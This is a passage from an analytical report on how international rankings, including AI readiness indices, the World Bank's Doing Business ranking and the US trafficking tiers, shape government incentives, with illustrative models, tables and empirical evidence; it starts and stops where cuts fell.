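| Real improvement | A ministry hires testers because an index gives points for publishing error rates | Rises | Better |
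| Substitution | A ministry moves its testers to a chatbot project because an index counts services and ignores tests | Rises | Worse |
| Paper compliance | Parliament requires impact assessments but pays nobody to read them | Rises | About the same |
| Falsified data | Officials report 40 AI systems in use, of which 25 are ordinary spreadsheets | Rises | About the same |
| Lobbying the compiler | A government persuades a publisher to count its AI investment agency as a safety institute | Rises | About the same |
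| Ignoring the ranking | A minister reads the result and changes nothing | Stays the same or falls | About the same |

In this table, substitution is the only response that makes the public less safe, but real improvement can also do so if the indicator measures only use. A ministry that doubles the number of AI systems in service has improved on such an indicator, but it may have deployed every new one hastily. Paper compliance, falsified data and lobbying would support the second premise of the charge but not the fourth, because none of them puts a system into use.

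These responses can be hard to tell apart. Levy Yeyati complains that compilers miss projects documented in Spanish or Portuguese, which suggests that a government could gain points cheaply and honestly by translating its documents. A government's letter asking a publisher to correct an error may look much like lobbying. Paper compliance is especially hard to identify early, because an oversight office with no staff in its first year could be a sham or could be waiting for its budget.

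One organisation may also respond in several ways at once. *Target Culture and How To Defeat It*, an article from the British research foundation ISRF, recounts what Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood found when the government set waiting-time targets for English hospitals. Hospitals practised substitution by bringing extra staff into emergency departments during the measurement period and cancelling operations elsewhere. They also gamed the figures by keeping patients queuing in ambulances until staff could see them within four hours of admission, and by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

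### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed at a conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its popular form in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that central banks had been choosing targets for the money supply. Each picked the measure of money that had kept the steadiest relationship with national income, but by 1975 those relationships had broken down most severely for the chosen measures. Goodhart intended his line as a joke and based it on limited observation.

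Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the original relationship can be real but depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. Suppose that 10 out of 20 countries have an AI oversight office, and 8 of those offices inspect systems. Having an office is then a good sign, because only governments that take oversight seriously have set one up. A compiler notices this and starts giving points for having an office. Three years later, 18 countries have an office but only 9 of the offices inspect systems, so the share that inspect has fallen from 80 to 50 per cent.

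Goodhart's law describes how a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target, which does not imply that conduct gets worse. Here the indicator has become much less informative, yet one more country inspects its AI systems than before.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more heavily people rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it becomes, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it should monitor. This is known as Campbell's law. One of his examples was police departments whose superiors judged them by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to many other unsolved burglaries, including, it seems, some he had not committed. This made the statistic unreliable and the courts less just. A similar case with AI would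 be a welfare office that sends complicated claims through an unsuitable model because a ranking counts the share of decisions that involve AI.

Both laws describe tendencies. Campbell called his own evidence mostly anecdotal and thought that some official figures, such as the census and the cost-of-living index, had held up fairly well. The amount of pressure on a metric also matters. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the problem as one of overuse, in which people rely on a metric so heavily that pushing it further stops helping or starts doing damage. A ranking that officials glance at once a year may be harmless or useful, but the same ranking would not be if their pay depended on it.

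### A ministry with ten units of effort

Neither law predicts how far effort will shift. For that, economists use a model from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Earlier models of pay had mostly treated a job as a single task, so a larger reward meant more work. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the worker has several tasks that draw on the same time and attention. A reward for one task may make the person work harder, and it also draws attention away from the rest. Their leading example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics said would lead teachers to drill basic skills at the expense of curiosity and clear writing.

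A simplified version fits a ministry with 10 units of effort, such as staff and money, to divide between deployment (*d*) and safeguards (*s*). It chooses the split that makes the following sum as large as possible:

a√d + b√s

Here *a* and *b* are how much the ministry cares about each task. The square roots stand for diminishing returns: the first tester finds the worst faults, and the tenth finds few. At the best split, moving a little effort from one task to the other gains nothing, so the last bit of effort must bring the same benefit in both:

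a ÷ (2√d) = b ÷ (2√s), which gives d/s = (a/b)²

If the ministry cares equally about both, with *a* and *b* at 1, it puts 5 units into each. Suppose a ranking makes success more attractive by 0.5 for deployment and 0.1 for safeguards. The ratio of deployment to safeguards spending becomes (1.5 ÷ 1.1)², or about 1.86, so the ministry moves about 1.5 units from safeguards to deployment.

| | a | b | Total effort | Deployment | Safeguards | Safeguards per unit of deployment |
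|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 1 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Ranking that favours deployment | 1.5 | 1.1 | 10 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.54 |
| The same ranking, with more effort | 1.5 | 1.1 | 15 | 9.8 | 5.2 | 0.54 |
| Ranking that favours safeguards | 1.1 | 1.5 | 10 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 1.86 |

The ranking reduces effort on safeguards even though it gives credit for them, because it gives more credit for deployment. The result could be different if the ranking also led the cabinet to give the ministry more staff and money. With 15 units of effort in total, 5.2 go to safeguards, slightly more than before the ranking. Safeguards return to their earlier level when total effort reaches about 14.3 units, an increase of 43 per cent. The effect of a ranking therefore depends on its weights and on whether it increases total effort or only redistributes it.

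Total effort is likely to grow where a ministry can easily hire. If each extra unit of effort always cost the same, a ministry that would stop at 10 units without the ranking would expand to 17.3 with it, and its effort on safeguards would rise to about 6. If the country has only a few dozen engineers who can test a model, and all of them already work for the government, total effort hardly changes and people are moved from testing to deployment.

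The last column of the table is more troubling for defenders of rankings. Deployment is hasty when safeguards don't match the risks, and the ministry with 15 units has spread slightly more protection over almost twice as much deployment. Each unit of deployment has 0.54 units of safeguards, whatever the total. A larger total would still help if one safeguard could serve many systems, as a central testing laboratory might. It would help much less with appeals, because twice as many wrongful suspensions need roughly twice as many people to hear the appeals.

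The two tasks also do not always compete. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, rewarding the measured task can help an unmeasured one if doing the first makes the second easier. A ministry that keeps careful records to run its fraud model has already done part of an auditor's work. It could also protect its safeguards by making a separate agency with its own budget responsible for them, so that the people who test a system are not the people under pressure to launch it.

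The simplified model is too optimistic in assuming that the ministry cares about safeguards for its own reasons and so always does some testing. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a building contractor who has no such concern. For a fixed fee, the contractor will work up to a comfortable limit and divide that time however the client asks. Once the client adds a bonus for finishing on time, the contractor puts all effort into speed and none into the care that nobody can measure. If that care is essential, the client does best to offer no bonus, even if the completion date is easy to check. A government indifferent to the people its systems affect would behave like the contractor.

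### Would the government have done it anyway?

The theory explains how a ranking could change a government's conduct, but sceptics doubt that it often does. In their view, a government that already wants to expand AI publishes a strategy, hires engineers and launches services. Its rank rises because the indicators measure those activities, and the minister then praises the ranking. The government's ambition caused both the reforms and the better rank. Countries can also copy their neighbours, follow a donor's advice or react to a new technology in the same years that a ranking appears.

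A weaker version of the scepticism is harder to refute. It holds that a ranking may change the timing of a reform, or help a minister win an argument with the treasury, without changing what the government wanted. That effect could still be important for hasty deployment, because moving a launch forward by six months may leave no time for testing. But it would not show that an index pushed a reluctant government into using AI.

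Researchers can separate the two accounts by comparing items that earn points with similar items that do not. A government acting on its own plans has no reason to limit itself to the items an index scores. In the invented figures below, an index covers half of a group of similar countries and gives points for an AI strategy but not for a public register of the AI systems that the government uses.

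| Share of countries with | Ranked, before → after | Unranked, before → after | Difference in growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI strategy (earns points) | 30% → 70% | 30% → 55% | 15 points |
| A public register (earns none) | 20% → 30% | 20% → 30% | 0 points |

The share of ranked countries with an AI strategy rose by 40 percentage points. It rose by 25 points among unranked countries, so that much of the increase would probably have happened without the index. The ranking seems to account for the other 15 points, because ranked countries were no quicker than unranked ones to set up registers.

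The effect of waiting-time targets could be studied by comparing England with Scotland and Wales, where hospitals faced no direct penalties or rewards of the sort England used. AI rankings are harder to study this way. The Oxford Insights index ranks almost every country, leaving few to compare against. Stanford's tool covers only a few dozen, but a compiler choosing so few will tend to pick countries where a lot is happening in AI, and those would probably have moved faster anyway.

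Changes in a ranking's method offer a way around this problem. When a publisher alters its weights, some countries fall even though their conduct has not changed, so a loss of ambition cannot explain the fall. If those governments then work on the items that lowered their rank, and similar governments whose ranks were unaffected do not, the ranking is the most likely reason. IMD's new method and the 2025 revision of the Oxford Insights index have both created such cases. The test would miss governments that ignore a fall because they know the new method caused it.

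Some scorecards also sort countries into groups, as the US government does with its tiers for action against human trafficking. Countries just above and just below a cutoff are nearly alike, but those below it receive a worse label. If those countries then reform more, the label is probably the cause. Few countries sit close to any one cutoff, so a researcher would need many years of results, and most AI rankings have existed for less than a decade.

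Statistics of this sort can show that a ranking had an effect without showing how. Doshi and colleagues found statistical evidence that states adjust reforms to improve their Doing Business rank, and added their experiment on investors and a study of India's efforts to climb the ranking to help explain how this happens. An experiment can establish that investors react to a rank, but finding out whether ministers had investors in mind requires meeting minutes, budgets and interviews. Even these sources need careful reading, because a reformer may exaggerate a ranking's importance to get a bill through parliament, and a minister whose project went wrong has good reason to deny having pursued a higher rank.

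## Doing Business, a ranking that scored speed

Of the older rankings, the World Bank's Doing Business most resembles AI rankings as critics describe them. It gave countries better scores for letting firms get things done faster. The Bank, which lends to governments for development, published the first of 17 editions in October 2003 and ended the project in September 2021. Political scientists have studied the ranking closely, and the Bank's own Independent Evaluation Group reviewed its effects in *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* (2022).

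### What the Bank counted

The first edition covered 133 countries with five indicators. The last covered 190 countries with 12 indicators, ten of which the World Bank combined into an overall score for the "ease of doing business". Bank staff asked lawyers, accountants, freight forwarders and other go-betweens how the rules would apply to a standard case, usually in the country's largest business city. *Dealing with construction permits*, a chapter of the 2012 edition, describes the case for building permits as a simple warehouse near the edge of the city. The Bank recorded how many steps the builder had to take, how many days they took and what they cost as a share of income per person.

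The Independent Evaluation Group calculated that 62.5 per cent of the total weight went to items on which less time, lower cost, fewer steps or fewer documents earned a better score. Another 25.6 per cent went to the presence of some legal or institutional feature, and 11.9 per cent to results observable in practice. A safety inspection counted as a step, took time and often carried a fee, so a government that abolished one could improve its score on all three measures of building permits.

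The Bank scored countries this way because its researchers believed that heavy regulation kept small firms from starting and growing. They set out to measure the burden on firms and did not try to measure what the public gained from the same rules.

The Bank put its first Doing Business figures online in 2002, added lists of the best and worst performers in 2005, and published a full ranking in 2006. Doshi and colleagues quote a 2005 Bank staff paper on the appeal of a single rank: "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win."

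### Leaders with a target rank

Many governments wrote target ranks into official plans. In May 2012 Vladimir Putin signed a decree ordering the Russian government to raise the country from 120th place in 2011 to 50th in 2015 and 20th in 2018. Indonesia's president, Joko Widodo, told ministries to draft detailed plans for reaching 40th place. India and Morocco aimed for the top 50, according to the Independent Evaluation Group. The Bretton Woods Project (2013), which monitors the World Bank and the IMF, reported that Zambia's aims for private-sector reform included rising from 100th to 50th, and that several donor countries used the rankings to judge such reforms.

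Governments also reorganised offices around the indicators. Morocco set up a committee that reported to the prime minister. In Rwanda, a special unit wrote an annual plan for Doing Business reforms, and a parliamentary committee could speed up the laws those reforms needed. By 2015, more than 50 states had reform committees that used the Bank's data.

Doshi and colleagues found that between 2007 and 2014, states with a committee made an average of 2.7 reforms a year and rose 11 places, while the others made 1.2 and fell 13 places. Each reform also raised a state with a committee by about 1.03 places, compared with 0.55 for a state without one. The researchers conclude that the committees helped governments choose reforms for their effect on the rank. Competence could explain some of the difference, since a committee with the president's backing may get larger reforms through.

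The two groups were similar in income, growth, type of government, World Bank loans and starting rank. But the researchers did not know when governments created the committees, so they could not check whether reforms sped up afterwards. A government already keen on deregulation might have set up a committee and passed reforms for that reason.

In English-language news from 2016, Doshi and colleagues found 51 stories in which senior officials from 26 countries discussed the ranking. Over 60 per cent of the stories quoted heads of state, ministers or deputy ministers, and officials from half the countries named a target rank. Because the researchers selected stories that quoted officials on the index, the sample leaves out governments that paid it no attention. It is therefore good evidence of what some leaders wanted, but it doesn't reliably show how many shared that aim.

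### Before and after 2006

Doshi and colleagues tested whether governments reformed more because the Bank published ranks. They used four measures of how difficult it is to start a firm, in 134 countries, before and after the first full ranking in 2006. One version of the test controlled for the size and growth of the economy, the type of government, World Bank loans, the previous year's figure and lasting differences between countries. The other also allowed for a steady yearly trend, in case the figures were already falling. The table shows their results converted into percentages.

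| Requirement for starting a firm | Change from 2006, no trend | Change from 2006, allowing for a trend |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum capital | −10% | 0% |
| Cost | −11% | −5% |
| Number of procedures | −3.5% | −2% |
| Days | −8% | −3% |

In the first version, all four requirements became lighter after 2006. In the second, the change in minimum capital disappears and the change in days could easily be chance. The changes in cost and procedures are statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, and many researchers would require 5. They are also small in any one year, though each year's figure in the model builds on the last. Over a long period they would add up to a fall of about 15 per cent in cost and 9 per cent in procedures, which would take a country from 11 steps to 10.

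The test may understate the ranking's effect, since governments could already see their figures from 2002 and some probably reacted before the full ranking appeared. It may also overstate the effect, because the Bank began ranking all these countries in the same year. Without an unranked group, researchers cannot separate the ranking's effect from those of other changes around 2006, such as a fashion for deregulation or cheaper online registration. The test also does not compare rules that earned points with similar rules that did not. The researchers call the effects modest and rely on their other evidence to support them.

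### What a bad rank does to investors

Doshi and colleagues recruited 150 investment professionals in the United States for the experiment on investors, all with more than five years in the industry. About three-quarters were portfolio managers, who buy and sell securities and have less to do with local permits than someone building a factory. Everyone read the same facts about an unnamed emerging economy: growth of 7 per cent, inflation of 6 per cent, unemployment of 10 per cent and income of $6,000 per person. One group read only these facts, a second also learned that the country ranked 30th in Doing Business, and a third learned that it ranked 130th. All then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to recommend investing there.

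| Comparison | Difference in average rating | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 30 against rank 130 | 1.13 points higher | 0.1% |
| No rank against rank 130 | 0.98 points higher | 0.2% |
| Rank 30 against no rank | 0.15 points higher | 68% |

The investors penalised the bad rank and gave almost no reward for the good one. This fits the fear of embarrassment better than the hope of glory, although the experiment tested only two ranks. The evidence for the penalty weakened when the researchers controlled for the investors' experience, strategy and other characteristics. The difference between no rank and 130th fell to 0.59 points, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 10 per cent of the time if the rank had no effect. The difference between 30th and 130th barely changed.

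An investor who has only four economic facts and a rank will give the rank more attention than one who has extensive research. The researchers stress that they did not show that a better rank brings in money. Governments may still feel much the same pressure, because leaders can act on the belief that it does, whether or not it is true. Serbia's prime minister, Aleksandar Vučić, said in 2016 that a better position would attract foreign and domestic investors.

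### India's climb

Narendra Modi made India's rank unusually prominent in national politics. Late in his campaign for prime minister, he blamed the governing Congress party for the poor rank. After winning in 2014, he set a target of 50th place and later raised it to 30th. About a month after he announced the effort, the department in charge published 46 proposals that followed the Bank's sub-indicators almost exactly. The government's measures included cutting the time to register a business from 27 days to one, simplifying application forms and moving licence applications online.

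Modi then used the same method on India's states. The central government, working with the Bank, scored them on a 98-point action plan and publicly praised or criticised them. In one edition, Modi's party led the governments of seven of the top ten states, which could reflect cooperation within the party or favouritism in the scoring. Before an election in Bihar, the finance minister attacked the chief minister for the state's 21st place. Officials in Delhi also lobbied the Bank's Doing Business team for a better national score.

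When India rose 30 places to 100th, Modi devoted a major speech to the rise. The opposition leader Rahul Gandhi replied that the government should ask Indians whether doing business had become easier for them.

Doshi and colleagues relied on Indian media and official sources for this case and avoided material from the Bank, which had an interest in the answer. They conclude that Modi would have been a reformer anyway and that the index gave his ambitions specific content. The match between the 46 proposals and the sub-indicators supports this conclusion. The government also made changes that earned no points, such as abolishing the Soviet-style Planning Commission. In India, then, the ranking seems to have determined which forms and deadlines officials worked on first, but it did not make a reluctant government deregulate.

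### What the reforms achieved

The Bank recorded 2,960 national reforms that made regulation lighter or better between the 2010 and 2020 editions of Doing Business, but it is much less clear whether they helped the economy. The Independent Evaluation Group studied ten countries in depth and found that most had improved their scores, but that the links to investment, jobs or productivity were tenuous. Morocco rose from 128th place to 53rd as growth and job creation slowed. Business groups and foreign investors in India said they did not feel the benefits of the country's rise in the ranking. Rwanda climbed to fourth for access to credit, but in a 2019 survey only 12 per cent of its firms had bank finance for investment.

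Slow growth does not show that a reform failed, because growth might have been slower still without it. The evaluators tried to settle the question statistically, but apparent links often disappeared when they added control variables. Unsure of these results, they deferred to the academic literature, where they found 103 studies that met their standards. Of these, 85 per cent associated the reforms with some benefit. For instance, high costs for starting a firm are associated with fewer new firms. The evidence supports the narrower claims in the Bank's reports much better than the larger ones about ending poverty.

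As a useful side effect of the ranking, several governments used the offices they had created for Doing Business to take on problems the index did not cover. Morocco's committee, for example, moved on to new subjects and to regions outside the first round of reforms. A minister who sets up an AI unit to improve the country's rank could likewise end up with people who know how to test software, if the government keeps the unit and gives it that job.

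### Points for weaker labour protection

Reforms that save a firm a week of paperwork are hard to object to. The dispute over Doing Business was about rules that slow firms down or raise their costs to protect other people, and labour law was the clearest case.

From the first edition, the Bank scored countries on what it later called the Employing Workers indicator. *The World Bank's "Employing Workers" index*, a research review, lists the indicator's parts as difficulty of hiring, rigidity of working hours and difficulty of firing. According to Bakvis in *How the World Bank & IMF Use the Doing Business Report*, a country scored worse if it limited the working week to less than 66 hours, required any notice before dismissal or had a minimum wage above a very low level. Bakvis worked for an international trade-union federation and was arguing a case, but the complaint was about scoring rules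 that anyone could check.

The results embarrassed the Bank. Belarus received a top rating for employing workers while the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, was condemning its treatment of workers and the European Union was withdrawing its trade preferences. The International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC) made that comparison in a 2008 statement, published by Scoop as *World Bank’s Doing Business Makes Unsubstantiated Assertions*. The ITUC's *World Bank ‘Doing Business’* notes that in April 2007 the Bank named Georgia its top reformer, partly for its labour reforms. ILO experts found that Georgia's reform and labour practices did not conform with four of the eight core labour conventions.

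Georgia is the example that best supports the view that the ranking eroded protection. Its government announced a plan to rise from 100th place to the top 20 in two years, then weakened labour law, and the Bank praised it for doing so. But ministers were deregulating in many areas, so they might have changed the law even without the ranking.

On 28 April 2009 the Bank announced that the indicator did not represent its policy and that staff should not base advice on it, as Aslam (2009), in *LABOUR*, reported. The Bank's internal evaluators and executive directors had criticised the indicator, as had outsiders, including the American congressman Barney Frank. According to NTUC Phl's *U-turn on Doing Business*, the Bank also promised to score countries favourably for protections that complied with ILO conventions, and to stop using the indicator in its assessments of countries' policies and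 institutions. It then dropped the indicator from the overall ranking in the 2011 edition, published in November 2010, but kept the data in an annex, as ITUC noted at the time. For about five years, from the first full ranking until that edition, countries could therefore gain rank by weakening labour protection.

Researchers at Cambridge have coded several decades of labour laws from around the world, and an earlier version of their index, which ran to 2013, showed worker protection improving steadily and gradually. Billa, Bishop and colleagues have since extended the index to 117 countries and to 2022 in *The impact of labour laws on the labour share of national income*. The earlier results do not fit the unions' strongest claim. *From Doing Business to B-Ready*, a union critique, blames the ranking for a deregulatory race to the bottom with disastrous consequences for workers, but a general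 race to the bottom should have lowered the earlier figures. Protection might still have improved faster without the ranking, and an average can hide exceptions like Georgia. The index also covers only the laws themselves, so it would miss a government that kept its labour code but stopped sending inspectors.

Part of the pressure on labour law was financial, because until 2009 a country's score on the indicator counted in assessments that affected its access to Bank funding. It is therefore hard to tell how much of any change in labour law came from the publicity of a rank and how much from dependence on that funding.

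### Building permits without building safety

The building-permit measure lasted much longer in its original form. From the 2006 edition to the 2015 edition, the Bank scored only steps, time and cost. The 2012 chapter shows what governments could gain credit for. In a table of countries that had made permits easier, the World Bank included these changes:

- Macedonia stopped requiring health and environmental approvals for construction projects.
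- Armenia dropped environmental impact assessments for projects of up to 1,500 square metres.
- Portugal ended compulsory municipal inspections and gave the oversight of construction to a licensed architect.

These changes differ in how much protection they removed. Armenia concentrated on larger projects, where the damage is likely to be greater. Portugal replaced one check with another. A licensed architect may be more competent than an overworked municipal inspector, but may also be reluctant to fail a client's building. Macedonia seems to have come closer to simply removing a check, although the same reform kept fire-protection approvals and made the municipality responsible for obtaining them. The score did not reflect these differences because it measured only the reduction in what the builder had to do.

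The Bank defended scoring speed by arguing that slow permits are themselves dangerous. If a permit takes too long or costs too much, people build without one, and no inspector sees the plans. The Bank cites some estimates that 60 to 80 per cent of building projects in developing economies went ahead without the proper permits. In Georgia, fewer than 45 per cent of projects had legal permits before a new process began in 2005. A country could make buildings safer by replacing 30 checks that everyone evades with ten that most builders accept. The same could be true of AI, since a ministry facing a two-year approval process may tell staff to use a chatbot unofficially.

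That argument works only if the remaining checks are good, and the Bank was not measuring their quality. The World Bank's *Doing Business 2016* acknowledged that the indicators had ignored quality controls and had not rewarded countries for proper safety mechanisms. The report discusses the collapse of the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh in April 2013, which killed more than 1,000 people. Its builders had added three floors beyond the permit and used substandard materials. The Bank did not suggest that its ranking had contributed to the disaster, which appears to have resulted from illegal building and poor enforcement.

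The Bank added a building quality control index starting with the 2016 edition. It covered the clarity of the rules, checks before, during and after construction, liability and insurance, and the qualifications of the professionals involved. For inspections, it measured both whether the law required them and whether they took place. Of the 176 economies that required a final inspection by law, 15 per cent rarely carried it out. The improved measure still left gaps, which the Independent Evaluation Group says include fire safety, hazardous materials, local geology and informal building.

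The new data also gave the Bank some support. Economies with more efficient permitting tended to have better quality controls too. But rich countries usually have both, since both require competent officials. The correlation shows that speed and safety can go together, but not what happens to safety when a poor country speeds up to rise in a ranking.

The evaluators found no rigorous evidence linking the permit measure to any outcome, good or bad, and no study of whether faster permits led to more fires, collapses or injuries. They warned that making it simpler to start a firm could harm the environment. They also noted that Indonesia's Omnibus Law, which amended over 70 laws to make business easier, weakened environmental screening. That law went far beyond what Doing Business scored, so Indonesia's wish to rank 40th can explain only part of it.

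The ranking therefore gave governments a reason to remove some protections, and a few removed them and received credit. It is unknown how many of them would have kept the protections without the ranking, or how many people were harmed, although critics of AI rankings often treat the damage from Doing Business as established.

### Rules on paper and permits in practice

The Bank asked lawyers how long a procedure should take under the rules, but firms often reported different times. In a 2011 paper cited by Doshi and colleagues, Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared the legal measures with the Bank's own surveys of firms and found the two largely unrelated. Some firms in countries that ranked low for construction permits got their permits faster than firms in countries that ranked high. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett published their argument in an economics journal in 2015.

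The Independent Evaluation Group repeated the comparison with later data and also found weak links.

| Measure | Correlation between the score and firms' reports |
|---|---|
| Time to import (2016–2020 editions) | 0.42 |
| Time to export (2016–2020 editions) | 0.35 |
| Time to get a construction permit | 0.23 |
| Time to get an electricity connection | 0.10 |

The correlations could be weak even if no government cheated, because a standard warehouse is unlike most real buildings and a firm with good connections may skip the queue. On average, firms reported getting permits and electricity sooner than the Bank's figures implied. The overall score did correlate, at 0.77, with managers' views of the burden of regulation in a World Economic Forum survey.

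Russia rose from 182nd to 26th on building permits within ten years, while some measures of firms' difficulties in business surveys got worse. In another country, which the evaluators do not name, the government thoroughly streamlined its permits, but businesses still had to meet an official at the end of the process who expected a bribe. The Bank also often gave credit when a government issued a law, before anyone had carried it out, so governments could earn a large part of their points by complying on paper.

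Reforms could also succeed without improving a country's indicators. Of 38 country programmes that included Doing Business reforms, 74 per cent achieved or mostly achieved their aims, but only 45 per cent saw the indicators improve. Laos reformed its trade procedures thoroughly but got credit for only two reforms. A government that wanted a better rank would have learned from such cases to do what the Bank counted, even when something else would have helped firms more.

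### The altered data and the end of the ranking

Gaming eventually happened inside the Bank itself. Outsiders had long complained that the data were fragile. In a presentation published by the German research institute IDOS, Elliott pointed out that the Bank had changed 40 per cent of the data points in 2007 after publishing them, without marking or explaining the changes. Elliott also showed that the average number of people answering a questionnaire ranged from one to 3.5 per country, depending on the topic. With so few respondents, changing one or two answers could move a score.

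In August 2020 the Bank suspended the ranking because of irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions. Its review found that China, ranked 78th in the 2018 edition, should have been 85th. In the 2020 edition, Saudi Arabia was ranked 62nd and should have been 63rd, while the United Arab Emirates stayed at 16th after the correction. The irregularities had lowered Azerbaijan's rank to 34th, when it should have been 28th.

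The Bank then hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reported in September 2021. Its investigators concluded that staff had changed China's data under pressure from senior aides in the president's office and from Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, while the Bank wanted China's support for a capital increase. They linked the change in Saudi Arabia's data to the country's importance to the Bank, partly as a paying client for its advice. Georgieva, who by then led the IMF, rejected the findings about her conduct. In October 2021 the IMF's executive board decided that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly and kept her in the post.

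The Bank's management closed Doing Business in September 2021, while the Independent Evaluation Group was making final revisions to its evaluation. Bank staff had repeatedly raised concerns with the evaluators about a conflict of interest, because the Bank both scored governments and sold them advice on how to score better. A client could stop paying if its indicators did not improve. The evaluators found no such concern among the governments they interviewed, but those governments had benefited from the arrangement and might have had little reason to complain.

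The scandal is strong evidence that powerful people cared about the ranking, since staff would have had little reason to raise China seven places if nobody had been paying attention. It provides no evidence that rankings weaken safeguards, because no regulation changed when staff altered the data.

### A successor with more in it

The Bank's replacement for Doing Business, called Business Ready or B-READY, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It gives no overall rank and scores three categories separately. According to the World Bank's *B-READY 2024 report* (2024), these are the quality of regulation, the public services that help firms comply with it, and how efficiently the system works in practice. Hungary, Estonia and Singapore each led one category, Lawder reported for Reuters in *World Bank launches new business climate survey*.

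Two changes address the old complaints. The Bank now combines experts' answers with surveys of firms, so a government should lose points if it passes a law and then ignores it. It also counts the interests of workers, consumers and the environment, as the World Bank's *Business Ready 2025* (2025) explains, and labour is one of the ten topics. On business location, which includes building permits, the World Bank's *B-READY 2025 data* show that public services and transparency lag far behind the quality of the rules. Doing Business would have missed much of that gap.

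The latest edition, the World Bank's *Business Ready (B-READY) 2025* (2025), came out on 29 December 2025 and covers 101 economies. The Bank plans a full edition for 2026 and aims to cover about 180 economies by 2027. Unions are not satisfied, and *From Doing Business to B-Ready* argues that the Bank is still pushing labour deregulation. B-READY is too new for anyone to know whether governments respond to its three scores as they did to the single Doing Business rank. If they respond less, the Bank will have given up some influence for a fairer measure.

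### From warehouses to AI

Doing Business had far less competition than any AI ranking. Doshi and colleagues counted online media mentions of eight rankings of business conditions between 2010 and 2017, and Doing Business received 65 per cent of the mentions, so a president who promised 50th place did not have to explain which ranking he meant. Because AI indices compete with one another, a minister with a bad result in one can usually quote a better result from another. This should make AI rankings less influential, though a government that has publicly committed itself to one index can no longer switch to another.

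The Bank also scored things a government could change quickly. A minister could abolish a step by decree and see the effect in the next edition. Much of what the broad AI indices score takes years to build, so officials who imitated the Doing Business committees would probably start with strategies and oversight bodies. A ranking of how many AI systems a government has in use would resemble Doing Business more closely, because a ministry can deploy a fraud model in months.

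A country could directly improve its Doing Business score by removing a protection. None of the AI indices described earlier awards points for abolishing an appeal or cancelling a test. At worst, they encourage ministries to neglect such safeguards. That incentive is weaker, but neglect is harder to detect than abolition because parliaments don't vote on it and index compilers don't list it as a reform.

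The Bank could influence governments through lending and advice as well as publicity. Between the 2010 and 2020 financial years, it used Doing Business in some 676 projects with commitments of $15.5 billion, and its staff wrote reform memos that told governments which changes would raise their scores. Among the publishers of AI indices described earlier, only the IMF lends to governments, though consultancies can also write such memos.

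The political use of a rank carries over to AI more easily, because it does not depend on what the indicators count. Modi could attack an opponent with a rank, and an opposition leader could do the same with an AI ranking even if neither side had read it. The experiment on investors suggests that a low rank would hurt more than a high one would help, so governments that have just had a bad result should feel the most pressure.

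Oxford Insights already scores governance and resilience, whereas the Bank did not score building safety until the eleventh edition that measured building permits. But the Bank then also asked whether inspections happened in practice. For most AI safeguards, no compiler of an AI readiness ranking has yet asked whether they are applied in practice.

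## The US trafficking tiers, a ranking that scores protection

A government can also earn a better grade by adding protection. Since 2001 the US State Department has graded other countries, usually every summer, on what they do about human trafficking. Trafficking covers forced labour, forced prostitution and any commercial sex involving children. In its Trafficking in Persons report, the department gives credit for laws against traffickers, convictions and help for victims. If international grading can make governments build safeguards, the effect should be visible here.

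### How the grades work

Congress set the standards for the tiers in the Trafficking Victims Protection Act of 2000. The U.S. Code's *Minimum standards for the elimination of trafficking* lists four, and the first three concern criminal law. A government should ban and punish trafficking, its penalties for the worst sex trafficking should match those for crimes such as rape, and its penalties for all severe trafficking should be harsh enough to deter it. The fourth standard is that a government should make "serious and sustained efforts" to eliminate trafficking, which US officials judge by twelve criteria. One of these is whether the government protects victims and avoids jailing or fining them for offences that resulted from being trafficked.

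The U.S. Department of State's *Request for Information for the 2026 Trafficking in Persons Report* (2026) explains how officials use the standards to assign one of four grades. The last column below shows how often they gave each grade over roughly the first decade, according to Kelley and Simmons's 2015 article on the report's effects, *Politics by Number*.

| Grade | Meaning | Share of ratings |
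|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | The government meets the minimum standards | 18% |
| Tier 2 | It does not, but is making significant efforts | About half |
| Tier 2 Watch List (from 2004) | As Tier 2, but with grounds for special scrutiny | 21% |
| Tier 3 | It neither meets the standards nor makes significant efforts | 11% |

After two consecutive years on the watch list, a country drops to Tier 3 unless it earns a better grade or the president grants a waiver of up to one year (U.S. Code, 2021). In 2026 Barbados was on the list for a second year, with no prosecutions, and no victims identified since 2021, according to The Rio Times' *Barbados Stays on Tier 2 Watch List* (2026). It will need a better grade or a waiver in 2027 to avoid Tier 3. One condition of the waiver is a written plan for making significant efforts, so a document can help a government delay the downgrade by another year.

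A Tier 3 ranking can also cost a country money, because the United States may withhold aid that is neither humanitarian nor trade-related and vote against loans to the country at the IMF and the development banks. EconoTimes' *U.S. Restricts FY 2027 Aid and Lending Over Trafficking Standards* (2026) describes the president's decision of 20 November 2026, which covered 20 countries and territories. He waived the aid, exchange-programme and lending restrictions for Cambodia and Laos, and the lending restrictions for five other countries, including Afghanistan and Venezuela. Kelley and Simmons point out that low grades rarely led to new sanctions in the early years, because presidents granted waivers and some of the countries were already under sanctions.

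### Whether the grades produced laws

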